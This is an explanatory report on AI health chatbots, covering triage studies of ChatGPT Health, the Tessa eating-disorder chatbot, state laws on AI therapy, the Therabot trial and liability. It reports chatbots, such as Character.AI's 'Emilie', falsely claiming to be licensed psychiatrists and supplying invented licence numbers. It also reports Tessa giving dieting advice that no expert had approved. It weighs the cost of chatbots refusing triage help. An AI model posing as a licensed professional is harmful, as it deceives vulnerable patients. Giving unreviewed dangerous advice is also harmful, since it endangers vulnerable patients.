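A hospital can limit what its own agent does, but those limits don't protect a patient who asks a chatbot at home. Suppose the patient on lisinopril wakes at night with a swollen lip and asks ChatGPT whether it can wait until the clinic opens. Lisinopril occasionally causes swelling that spreads to the tongue and throat and blocks the airway, so the safe answer is to get emergency care now. Judging how urgently someone needs care, called triage, is a clinical decision. If the chatbot advises waiting and the patient goes back to bed, the chatbot has in effect acted at level 5 on the scale of autonomy.

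### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate area of ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and presents it as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments. That wording may keep the product outside the FDA's definition of a medical device. But advice about urgency is triage, and OpenAI says on the same page that doctors helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

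At first only a small group of users had access. On 23 July OpenAI opened the product to all US adults, including those on the free plan. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated area. Users can therefore now let ChatGPT draw on their connected records in any conversation. The company also moved to newer models, GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones.

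Connected records could help the patient with the swollen lip, since the medication list might include lisinopril even if the patient does not mention it. But OpenAI warns that the records may be incomplete or out of date, and users can ask health questions without connecting any records.

### The Mount Sinai test

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as oxygen levels and blood test results. Three doctors independently rated the urgency of all 60 cases, using medical societies' guidelines, and then agreed on an answer. They accepted two adjacent levels of urgency in half of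 the cases and only one level in the rest.

The researchers ran each case in 16 variants, for a total of 960 replies. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first.

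| Correct advice (cases with one right answer) | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough (under-triage) | Too urgent (over-triage) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

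The widely reported figure of 52% is therefore correct, but it represents 33 of 64 replies about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot triaged these correctly in all 128 replies. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged in 17% of replies.

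Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because both depend heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. One reviewer also pointed out, in the journal's peer review file, that the variants mostly did not change the advice, so the 960 replies provide less evidence than 960 separate tests would.

The asthma case is still worrying because the chatbot usually advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler had only partly helped. In the version with measurements, low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide suggested that the patient's breathing could soon fail. In several replies, the chatbot treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that in one asthma case, the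 chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. More data would not have solved this problem, since all five errors on ketoacidosis were in the version that included the blood results.

Measurements did reduce over-triage. Among patients who could safely stay at home, the chatbot sent 34% to a doctor when it had measurements and 95% when it didn't. Some of this caution seems reasonable. One of these patients was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and many doctors would probably not fault a recommendation to make an appointment.

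Race and gender had no statistically significant effect. But in borderline cases, the advice changed in 13% of replies when someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. Most changes were towards less urgent care, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). The answer could be affected if the patient with the swollen lip adds that their partner thinks it is just a mosquito bite.

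### The suicide banner

ChatGPT Health was designed to direct users at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. The researchers found that its crisis banner appeared in all 16 replies to a patient who described suicidal thoughts and a method, but in none of the 16 replies when the same case included measurements. When they extended the test to seven scenarios, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 replies.

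The banner appeared in 17% of replies when the patient had identified a method and in 20% when the patient had not. These figures suggest that the alerts were erratic more than "inverted relative to clinical risk", the phrase that Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, used in Mount Sinai's announcement. A missing banner does not mean that the written reply ignored the danger, and in the main test only one of 64 replies to clear-cut psychiatric cases under-triaged the patient. But a safeguard that disappears when a patient pastes in blood results is unreliable, and a user cannot know that it should have appeared.

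### OpenAI's reply and tests of newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The criticism is fair, since few patients ask for a single-letter answer and forbid follow-up questions. When a reviewer raised a similar point, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their cases were complete and well organised, so real users would probably get worse advice.

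*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format matters, using the same 60 cases and six newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It did not test ChatGPT Health. The table shows results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases behind the 52% figure.

| How the case was worded | How the model had to answer | Under-triage |
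| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter only | 21% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Freely | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Freely | 50% |

In the last row, every reply that counted as under-triage advised the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis, a typical reply told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if they could not check or if the readings were high. The scoring had no category for conditional advice, so such replies counted as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the replies considered most of them safe and did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient.

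This makes the 52% figure look unstable, but it does not show that the advice works. A conditional plan leaves the last step of triage to the patient, who has to take the reading, understand it and act on it at night. The doctor judged only whether the advice was sound and did not assess whether a frightened patient would follow it.

Newer models seem to miss fewer emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on respiratory questions. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Asking a model how sure it is would not help a patient identify the misses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all of them.

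OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports progress. A panel of doctors judged that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or referrals less often than older models, and less often than doctors who wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself and did not publish a rate of missed emergencies on the page. The panel graded the replies, so its results do not show whether people would make good decisions after reading them.

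### Why people did worse than the models

The Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested those decisions with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each received up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

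The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
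| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Better than people using models | About the same as people using models |

On their own, the models were very good at naming conditions but mediocre at triage, so users caused only part of the failure. Accuracy fell much more for conditions than for triage when people used the models. First, when people described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. Then many people left that condition out of their final answer.

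The first loss occurred largely because people did not know which facts mattered. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

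The second loss came when people chose between the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so their choices were hardly better than chance.

A clinician prevents much of this by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone in 66 of 80 new patients. The patient with the swollen lip may not think to mention a tablet they have taken for three years without trouble, but a triage nurse would ask about medicines.

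The study is limited because its participants imagined symptoms they did not have, whereas people who are really ill may try harder and can report details that a written scenario omits. The models also date from 2024. OpenAI told OPB that an earlier study, apparently this one, used an old version of ChatGPT and that the company has since addressed some of the concerns. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, which should reduce the first loss but does less about the second. Among the newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash asked the patient a question in 52% of its free replies and Claude Opus in only 17%.

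Developers cannot easily find these failures without testing with real people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, compared with about 43% for real participants. The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios real people would find difficult.

### Whether a disclaimer helps

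By 2025, chatbots rarely included a disclaimer in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. Across 2022 to 2025, disclaimers were particularly rare in answers about drug safety (2.5%) and emergencies (4.8%), where a mistake could do the most harm. The researchers queried the models directly, so their figures do not include standing notices on a chatbot's website, such as "AI can make mistakes". They also did not count advice to see a doctor.

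Models can also show caution in how they word an answer. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases from the viewpoint of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. Many models answered clinicians in the style of a professional consultation, but gave caregivers and patients hedged, simplified advice. Advice to see a professional is more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the reader something to do, but it is incomplete as triage unless it specifies how soon. "Talk to your doctor about the swelling" could lead the patient on lisinopril to wait until morning.

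Longer warnings may not solve the problem. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards describing the risks of language models in an experiment with 500 people. The cards reduced people's trust in AI for health information, especially when the cards were about health. But they did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI, except for those who already knew more about it. The experiment measured attitudes, so it does not show whether anyone would have made better decisions.

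A more basic weakness of a general disclaimer is that it applies equally to good and bad advice. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes gives the patient a reason to stay in bed even when it has correctly told them to go to hospital, and does not help them see what is wrong when it incorrectly says that the swelling can wait. The disclaimer also relies on users to check the answer, although users who could do that would have had less need to ask ChatGPT.

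### The cost of refusing to answer

If ChatGPT refused to give triage advice, it would avoid giving bad advice but leave many users with nobody to ask. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. It also cites a 2026 survey in which 41% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Even Nadkarni, whose team found the missed emergencies, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real".

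These are strong reasons to compare a chatbot with what people would do without it, rather than with a doctor who is unavailable. The Oxford-led study made that comparison and found that people with a chatbot did about as well at triage as people without one, so they would have lost little if it had refused to help. But many of the people without a chatbot used the website of Britain's National Health Service, and patients elsewhere may have no equally good alternative. Today's models are also better, so people probably lose more from a refusal now than they did in 2024, although tests on models alone can't show how much more.

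Poor access to care also makes bad advice more harmful. Patients who have no regular doctor to give them a second opinion the next morning may rely on the chatbot's reassurance for days. Needless referrals also burden these patients more, because seeing a doctor about a harmless sore throat may require a long drive and a day off without pay.

A chatbot has options between refusing to help and giving a full consultation. *CARE-Bench* suggests that when a patient's description is incomplete, the best reply may be a targeted question with brief safety advice, instead of a long answer that mixes home remedies, emergency warnings and questions. For the swollen lip, the chatbot could ask which medicines the patient takes and tell them to call an ambulance if their tongue swells or breathing becomes difficult. If the patient mentions lisinopril, the chatbot should tell them to get emergency care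 immediately, even if the swelling has not spread.

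## Therapy chatbots and the Illinois law

OpenAI chose to offer health advice through ChatGPT, but the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, maintains that it never chose to offer the weight-loss advice its chatbot, Tessa, was giving people in May 2023. Tessa's role had grown in several steps, and nobody has admitted to approving the result. Some states have since limited what such chatbots may do, and Illinois has one of the strictest laws.

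### How Tessa acquired unscripted answers

Tessa dates from 2018, according to Gizmodo. It delivered a course on body image using replies that specialists had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead its development, said the team avoided generated text because AI was not ready for people at risk of eating disorders. The company Cass ran the service for NEDA for free. The timeline below mostly follows Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

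| Date | What happened | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Cass adds a question-and-answer feature that can generate new replies | Cass; NEDA denies that anyone told it |
| October 2022 | Tessa recommends fruit over "unhealthy" snacks, and NEDA passes on the complaint | Both; Cass blames the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it |
| Early 2023 | A generated reply breaks NEDA's guidelines | Both, according to Cass; NEDA's chief executive does not know which incident Cass means |
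| 31 March 2023 | NEDA tells volunteers that it will close its helpline and "pivot" towards Tessa | NEDA and its volunteers |
| Late May 2023 | Tessa advises Sharon Maxwell, who has had an eating disorder, to cut 500–1,000 calories a day | The public, once Maxwell posts about it |
| 30 May 2023 | NEDA announces that it has taken Tessa down | Everyone |

Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says that NEDA's contract covered the 2022 upgrade. NEDA told Cheddar News that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Whichever account is right, NEDA knew by October 2022 that Tessa could give bad advice about food, and it still promoted the chatbot while preparing to close a helpline that had run for more than 20 years. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that these were separate decisions and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could provide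 the same human connection.

*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that Thompson also pointed to a randomised trial with 700 women. The television station WMAR mentions two small studies in which Tessa reduced concerns about weight but was "limited in understanding and responding appropriately". The researchers had studied the scripted version as a way to prevent eating disorders. They did not test the generated answers that came later, or how Tessa would serve people who might otherwise have called the helpline.

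Experts had approved every possible reply in Tessa's original script, much as a doctor approves UpDoc's insulin rule in advance. After the upgrade, Tessa could send users replies that no expert had seen, which is level 5 on the scale of autonomy. In OWASP's terms this is excessive functionality, because NEDA wanted a fixed course and got software that could answer open-ended questions. Gizmodo reports that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users had received harmful advice.

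A contract could have required NEDA's written approval and a new test before Cass changed how Tessa produced its replies. Someone would then have had to decide whether to extend Tessa's role. But a script doesn't guarantee safe advice either, since, if Cass is right, the snack advice was in the script.

### What the Illinois Act allows and forbids

Illinois legislators unanimously passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, according to the state's licensing regulator, IDFPR (2025), and it took effect in August 2025. What the Act covers depends largely on the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*. It defines therapy as any service meant to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. It defines therapeutic communication as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting intended to address someone's mental, emotional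 or behavioural health, including offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress.

A licensed therapist may delegate two kinds of work to AI. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and drafting messages about practical arrangements. Supplementary support covers preparing records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track progress, and organising referrals or outside resources for the client. The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the software produces.

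If the software records or transcribes a session, the therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

The Act then lists four things a therapist may not let AI do.

- **Make independent therapeutic decisions.** This rules out levels 4 and 5.
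- **Communicate therapeutically with clients.** The ban covers direct interaction "in any form", so it applies even if the therapist watches the conversation live.
- **Produce recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval.** Level 3 is therefore legal for a treatment plan.
- **Detect emotions or mental states.** This applies even at level 1, where the software only informs the therapist.

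Oddly, the Act allows software to draft a whole treatment plan for a therapist's approval, but not to alert the therapist that a client sounds anxious. The Act contains no reason for regulating emotion detection more strictly than treatment planning.

These four limits apply to therapists, but a broader clause also covers app companies. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. The law's definition of "licensed professional" leaves out physicians, so a literal reading would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all. Legislators presumably meant to leave doctors to the state's medical laws, but in that case the four limits on AI don't apply to psychiatrists either.

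The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with experience of mental illness or addiction, and public self-help or educational material that is not presented as therapy. IDFPR can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

### Three products under the Act

Suppose a client in Chicago sees a therapist every Tuesday about panic attacks.

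A therapist can use an AI note-taker if the client agrees in writing. A draft note that records the client's words, such as "I thought I was dying", is ordinary supplementary support. If the software adds that the client's voice suggested severe anxiety, it has probably detected an emotion. A language model may well infer a mood while summarising a conversation, so the vendor would have to prevent this. The difference between summarising a conversation and detecting emotion will sometimes be unclear.

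The therapist also wants to offer a chatbot for the days between sessions. The law allows it to remind the client about an appointment. But if the client writes at 2 a.m. during a panic attack, the law doesn't allow it to talk them through a breathing exercise, even one the therapist chose. Therapists in Illinois therefore can't have a chatbot deliver therapy under rules they set in advance, the way doctors set rules for UpDoc. An audio recording of the same exercise would probably count as self-help material.

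A general companion app is the hardest to classify. The client describes the panic attack, and the app replies with sympathy and the same breathing exercise. Its maker can argue that it sells entertainment or companionship, not treatment. That argument is weaker if the app advertises relief from anxiety or one of its characters claims to be a therapist. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) notes that many state laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they are not explicitly marketed for therapy.

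An app that no clinician has ever looked at can therefore legally say things that would be illegal from a chatbot supervised by a therapist. This is a serious weakness because general products account for much of the use. According to Steptoe, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Federal regulation does not fill the gap, since none of the more than 1,200 AI devices the FDA had authorised by mid-2026 was for mental health.

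### Nevada, California and the laws of 2026

Nevada banned therapy chatbots two months before Illinois did. Assembly Bill 406 stops AI providers from offering chatbots built to deliver mental health care, or from claiming that a chatbot can deliver it (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*). Licensed providers may use AI for paperwork but must check the output. The law also covers public schools, where staff may not ask AI whether a student's words suggest a crisis. A violation can cost up to $15,000.

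California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI from implying, through titles or phrases in its advertising or replies, that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A chatbot that provides therapy while making clear that it is software does not break this rule. The law would apply to a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist with an invented licence, but it would not have covered Tessa, which gave harmful advice without falsely claiming to be licensed.

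The table compares these laws with two others that Lopopolo describes.

| State | May a chatbot offer therapy if it admits to being AI? | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | No | A licensed professional must conduct therapy |
| Nevada | No | Providers may not offer or advertise AI as mental health care |
| California (AB 489) | This law does not forbid it | No implied health licence |
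| Utah | Yes | Disclosure that it is AI, and limits on advertising and on sharing users' data |
| New York | Yes, if it is a companion chatbot | Detection of self-harm risk, referral to a crisis line, and a reminder every three hours that it is AI |

Utah encourages companies to plan for safety by giving those that file a thorough safety policy with the state a defence against claims that their chatbots practised therapy without a licence. Filing a policy does not show that a chatbot helps anyone, however. Utah also lets Legion Health's AI renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs.

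Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Bans on AI therapy took effect in Vermont in June, Maine in July and Colorado in August, and Rhode Island's will follow on 1 January 2027. Tennessee's law, in force since July, prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. In November, Ruder (2026) counted all five states alongside Illinois and Nevada in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*. Including Tennessee is slightly generous, because its rule is closer to California's ban on false credentials than to Illinois's ban on AI therapy itself.

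The Star reported that by September 2025 some apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others were making no changes until the law became clearer.

### Cases over claimed licences

The most prominent enforcement cases rely on older laws. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over Emilie, the chatbot character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the investigator found Emilie by opening a free account, searching for "psychiatry" and choosing a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When the investigator reported feeling sad and empty, Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

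Pennsylvania is asking for a court order to stop the conduct, including a preliminary injunction, according to the Shapiro Administration. The state's Medical Practice Act does not require it to prove that anyone was injured. This makes the old law quick to use, but an order against falsely claiming a licence would not stop a chatbot from giving the same advice without claiming one.

The Keystone reports that Character.AI defends its platform as entertainment and points to disclaimers telling users not to rely on it for professional advice. The disclaimers seem weak in this case, because the investigator asked directly whether Emilie had a Pennsylvania licence, as a careful user would, and the answer was yes.

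Newsday identifies two open legal questions. The first is whether software can practise medicine. The court may not have to answer this, since the complaint accuses the company of unlawful practice for allowing a character to pose as a doctor. The second is whether a federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for users' posts also covers chatbots. Users create Character.AI's characters, which helps the company's defence, but the company's own model generated Emilie's licence number.

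White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that chatbots on other platforms, including Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when a journalist asked. In some cases the journalist had to write the description that made the chatbot pose as a doctor, so the tests are stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of users often meeting fake doctors by accident.

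In August 2025, Texas also began investigating whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed themselves as mental health tools. A private lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

Character.AI's finances have complicated the Pennsylvania case. The company was due to respond to the complaint by 1 September. On 12 October it filed for bankruptcy to sell itself, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Two days later, dozens of state attorneys general gave the bankruptcy court their conditions for any buyer, which included removing characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). According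 to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), a draft sale contract left out all nine conditions.

On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the buyer as committed to high safety standards but does not mention fake doctors. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. If the sale goes through without the states' conditions, Pennsylvania could win an order against a company that no longer runs the chatbots.

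### Evidence that a therapy chatbot can help

The best evidence against a complete ban comes from Therabot, a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. They trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of Therabot.

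The researchers recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. Users spent an average of about six hours with it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the average improvements after eight weeks.

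| Condition | Average reduction with Therabot |
| --- | --- |
| Depression symptoms | 51% |
| Anxiety symptoms | 31% |
| Concerns about weight and body image, in people at risk of an eating disorder | 19% |

Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because people often join a trial when they feel particularly bad. The comparison with the waiting list is fairer, and Therabot's users improved significantly more in all three groups at both four and eight weeks. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the results comparable to standard outpatient therapy, although no group in the trial received it. Heinz and colleagues recommend testing Therabot against an active alternative and against a similar amount of time with a human therapist.

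The human monitoring is just as relevant to the law. Therabot's replies reached users without prior approval, and researchers checked conversations afterwards, so the trial was at level 4. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, or about once for every seven people given the app. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff made about one correction per 2,000 messages. The rate of inappropriate replies would be higher if staff missed any.

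That is a low rate for a chatbot, but a company with 100,000 similar users would need staff for about 14,000 safety interventions. The trial therefore supports using a chatbot backed by a clinical team, but provides little evidence about using it without one. Michael Heinz, the lead researcher, said at the time that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

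Supporters of bans can reasonably add that supervision tends to weaken once a product is on sale. Even in the Boston study of AMIE, clinicians did not always get to read the AI's material in time. A regulator can check whether a company offers AI therapy far more easily than whether its staff read the conversations carefully. Tessa also shows that a chatbot with good trial results may change after the trial.

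The harm from a ban falls mainly on people who have no therapist. According to Jacobson, the United States has one provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, and some used it most when help is hardest to find, such as in the middle of the night. People who lose access to a purpose-built app could turn instead to ChatGPT, which was not designed for therapy.

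The Illinois Act treats a monitored, tested chatbot the same as a new, untested one. It has no exception for research, so repeating the Therabot trial in Illinois might be illegal. A ban on unsupervised therapy would fit the evidence better than a ban on all therapeutic conversation, since Heinz and Jacobson themselves want clinicians to oversee the software.

Vermont's law comes closer to this. Digital Health Insights reports that it permits AI therapy in studies that a research ethics board has approved. That matters for Therabot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that it was in beta testing in July 2026, with several more trials finishing or about to start. Heinz and Jacobson have also founded a company to bring it to market, which gives them a financial interest in the results. Outside a study, Vermont requires a professional to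 review and approve AI-assisted services first. Even if Therabot passed every trial, it could still be unable to reply to a patient at night unless a clinician was available to approve the message.

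## Liability and trust when an AI makes the decision

Licensing laws such as Illinois's restrict in advance what an AI may do. If a patient is injured in the United States, who has to pay, if anyone, depends heavily on whether a clinician used the software's output or the software dealt with the patient directly.

### One dosing error

Suppose the patient on 10 mg of lisinopril asks for a renewal and writes, "I've been taking two." The patient means two drugs, lisinopril and spironolactone, which both raise potassium. The software interprets this as two tablets and sets the new dose at 20 mg. It also does not account for last month's high potassium result. The patient's potassium rises further, and an ambulance takes them to hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm.

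The patient could sue for negligence, which requires showing that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused the injury. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and a doctor's conduct is compared with what a reasonably prudent doctor in the same specialty and circumstances would have done. The patient could also sue under product liability, where a maker can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of a risk. Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

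| Who set the dose | Doctor | Clinic or hospital | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI recommends 20 mg, doctor writes the prescription (level 2) | Probably liable for not checking the potassium | Usually liable for doctors it employs, and perhaps for choosing the tool badly | Hard to sue successfully |
| Doctor approves 20 mg in a queue (level 3) | Much the same, because the doctor signed | As above, and perhaps for a queue too fast to review | Hard to sue, unless the design hid the result |
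| AI sends 20 mg alone (level 5) | Probably not liable without some role in the case | Perhaps liable for letting the AI act | Most exposed, but on unsettled legal grounds |

### When a doctor writes the prescription

A reasonable doctor checks a patient's potassium before doubling a dose of lisinopril, and has the same duty when software suggests the increase. For assistive tools, most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The hospital can also be negligent in its own right, for example if it ignored reports that the tool misread doses. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello advises hospitals to monitor the riskiest tools most closely and to record exactly which version they are using.

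A developer can use its contract as a defence. *Sampson v. HeartWise* was a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The licence left reading scans and making diagnoses to the clinic, so the court found that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. The ruling does not bind courts in other states, but any developer can write a similar clause.

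The developer may also invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts created for drugs and devices. Under this rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor has met its duty to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can pass the warnings on. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, think the rule may still protect developers whose software works behind a clinician.

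*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* objects that the doctrine assumes the doctor is well placed to judge the risk. When a language model produces a fluent but invented chain of evidence, the developer is better placed to detect the failure than a doctor at work. The objection is strong for invented evidence but weaker in the lisinopril case, where the potassium result was in the record and any doctor could have understood it.

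### When a doctor approves it in a queue

A doctor who signs the renewal in a batch of forty is in much the same legal position as one who wrote it, but the evidence differs. The log might show that the doctor opened the case for six seconds, which could help the patient's lawyer against both the doctor and a clinic that allowed so little time. Mello argues, counterintuitively, that tools with a person in the loop may be more likely to make hospitals and clinicians liable, because the error may be connected to how the person used the software.

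A doctor who rejects the software's advice also takes a legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues described in the journal NEJM AI. In each case, a radiologist missed something on a CT scan.

| What the radiologist missed | Jurors who sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it |
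| --- | --- |
| A brain bleed, which led to irreversible brain damage | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer, from which the patient died | 78.7% |

In both cases, jurors sided with the patient more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. The effect was smaller when jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. That makes sense, because a warning from a tool with many false alarms is weaker evidence that the doctor was careless. The smaller effect also gives hospitals a reason to measure their tools' error rates.

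These were mock jurors, and the AI was right in both cases, but earlier jury research had a similar result. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports that people thought it more reasonable for a doctor to accept even non-standard advice from an AI than to reject it. A doctor who suspects that 20 mg is wrong may therefore feel legally safer signing. In radiology, Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

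The standard of care may also change. Etkin and Joralemon cite legal scholars who expect that, as the tools improve, failing to consult one could itself become malpractice. They add that clinicians should have a duty to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them. American clinicians should already ask about every substance a patient takes, but that does not cover a drug the patient has stopped on a chatbot's advice. Asking about chatbots would take seconds, so it seems sensible even if no court requires it.

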